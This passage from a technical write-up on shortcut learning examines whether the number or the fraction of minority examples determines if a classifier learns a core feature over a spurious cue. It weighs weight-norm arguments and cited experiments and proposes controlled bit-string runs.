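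Comparing weight lengths suggests why this might work. Suppose that h majority photographs show no usable animal shape. A classifier that relies on the cue can fit these photographs without longer weights, but one that relies on the core feature has to memorise them, which adds h/m² to the squared length of its weights. The number of minority examples needed to favour the core feature then rises by h/4. With m² = 100 and B = 2, 100 such photographs raise this number from about 19 to about 44, so removing them could change the outcome for a dataset with 30 minority examples.

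### Whether the count or the fraction predicts success

In the linear model with a noise-free core feature, the number of minority examples predicts whether training eventually succeeds, and their fraction of the dataset predicts how long it takes. Only distinct examples count toward the number, because duplicates change the speed of training but not the final classifier.

The experiments fit this division only loosely, because they rarely vary the number of minority examples separately from their fraction. When Qiu and colleagues raised the agreement rate on a fixed number of strings, both fell. Their results show that a finite dataset can turn a delay in learning the invariant feature into a failure to learn it, but not which of the two quantities was responsible.

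The copying experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of the minority fraction from that of the minority count. They duplicated majority images to reduce the minority fraction from 50% to 9%, while keeping the same distinct minority images. After a fixed amount of training, the network relied more on the cue when the fraction was lower, so the fraction matters even when the count is constant. They did not vary the count at a fixed fraction or test whether longer training would have removed the difference.

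None of these studies varies the dataset size and the agreement rate independently while tracking both learning time and final accuracy. This would be easy to do with the bit-string tasks. One set of runs could keep 400 minority strings while p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.999, which requires datasets of 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 strings. If the count determines the outcome, all three runs should reach similar minority accuracy, but each should take about ten times as long as the one before. Another set could hold p at 0.99 and change only the number of strings. If the fraction determines the outcome, minority accuracy should stay about the same, as long as even the smallest dataset is large enough for the network to learn the core feature without a cue.
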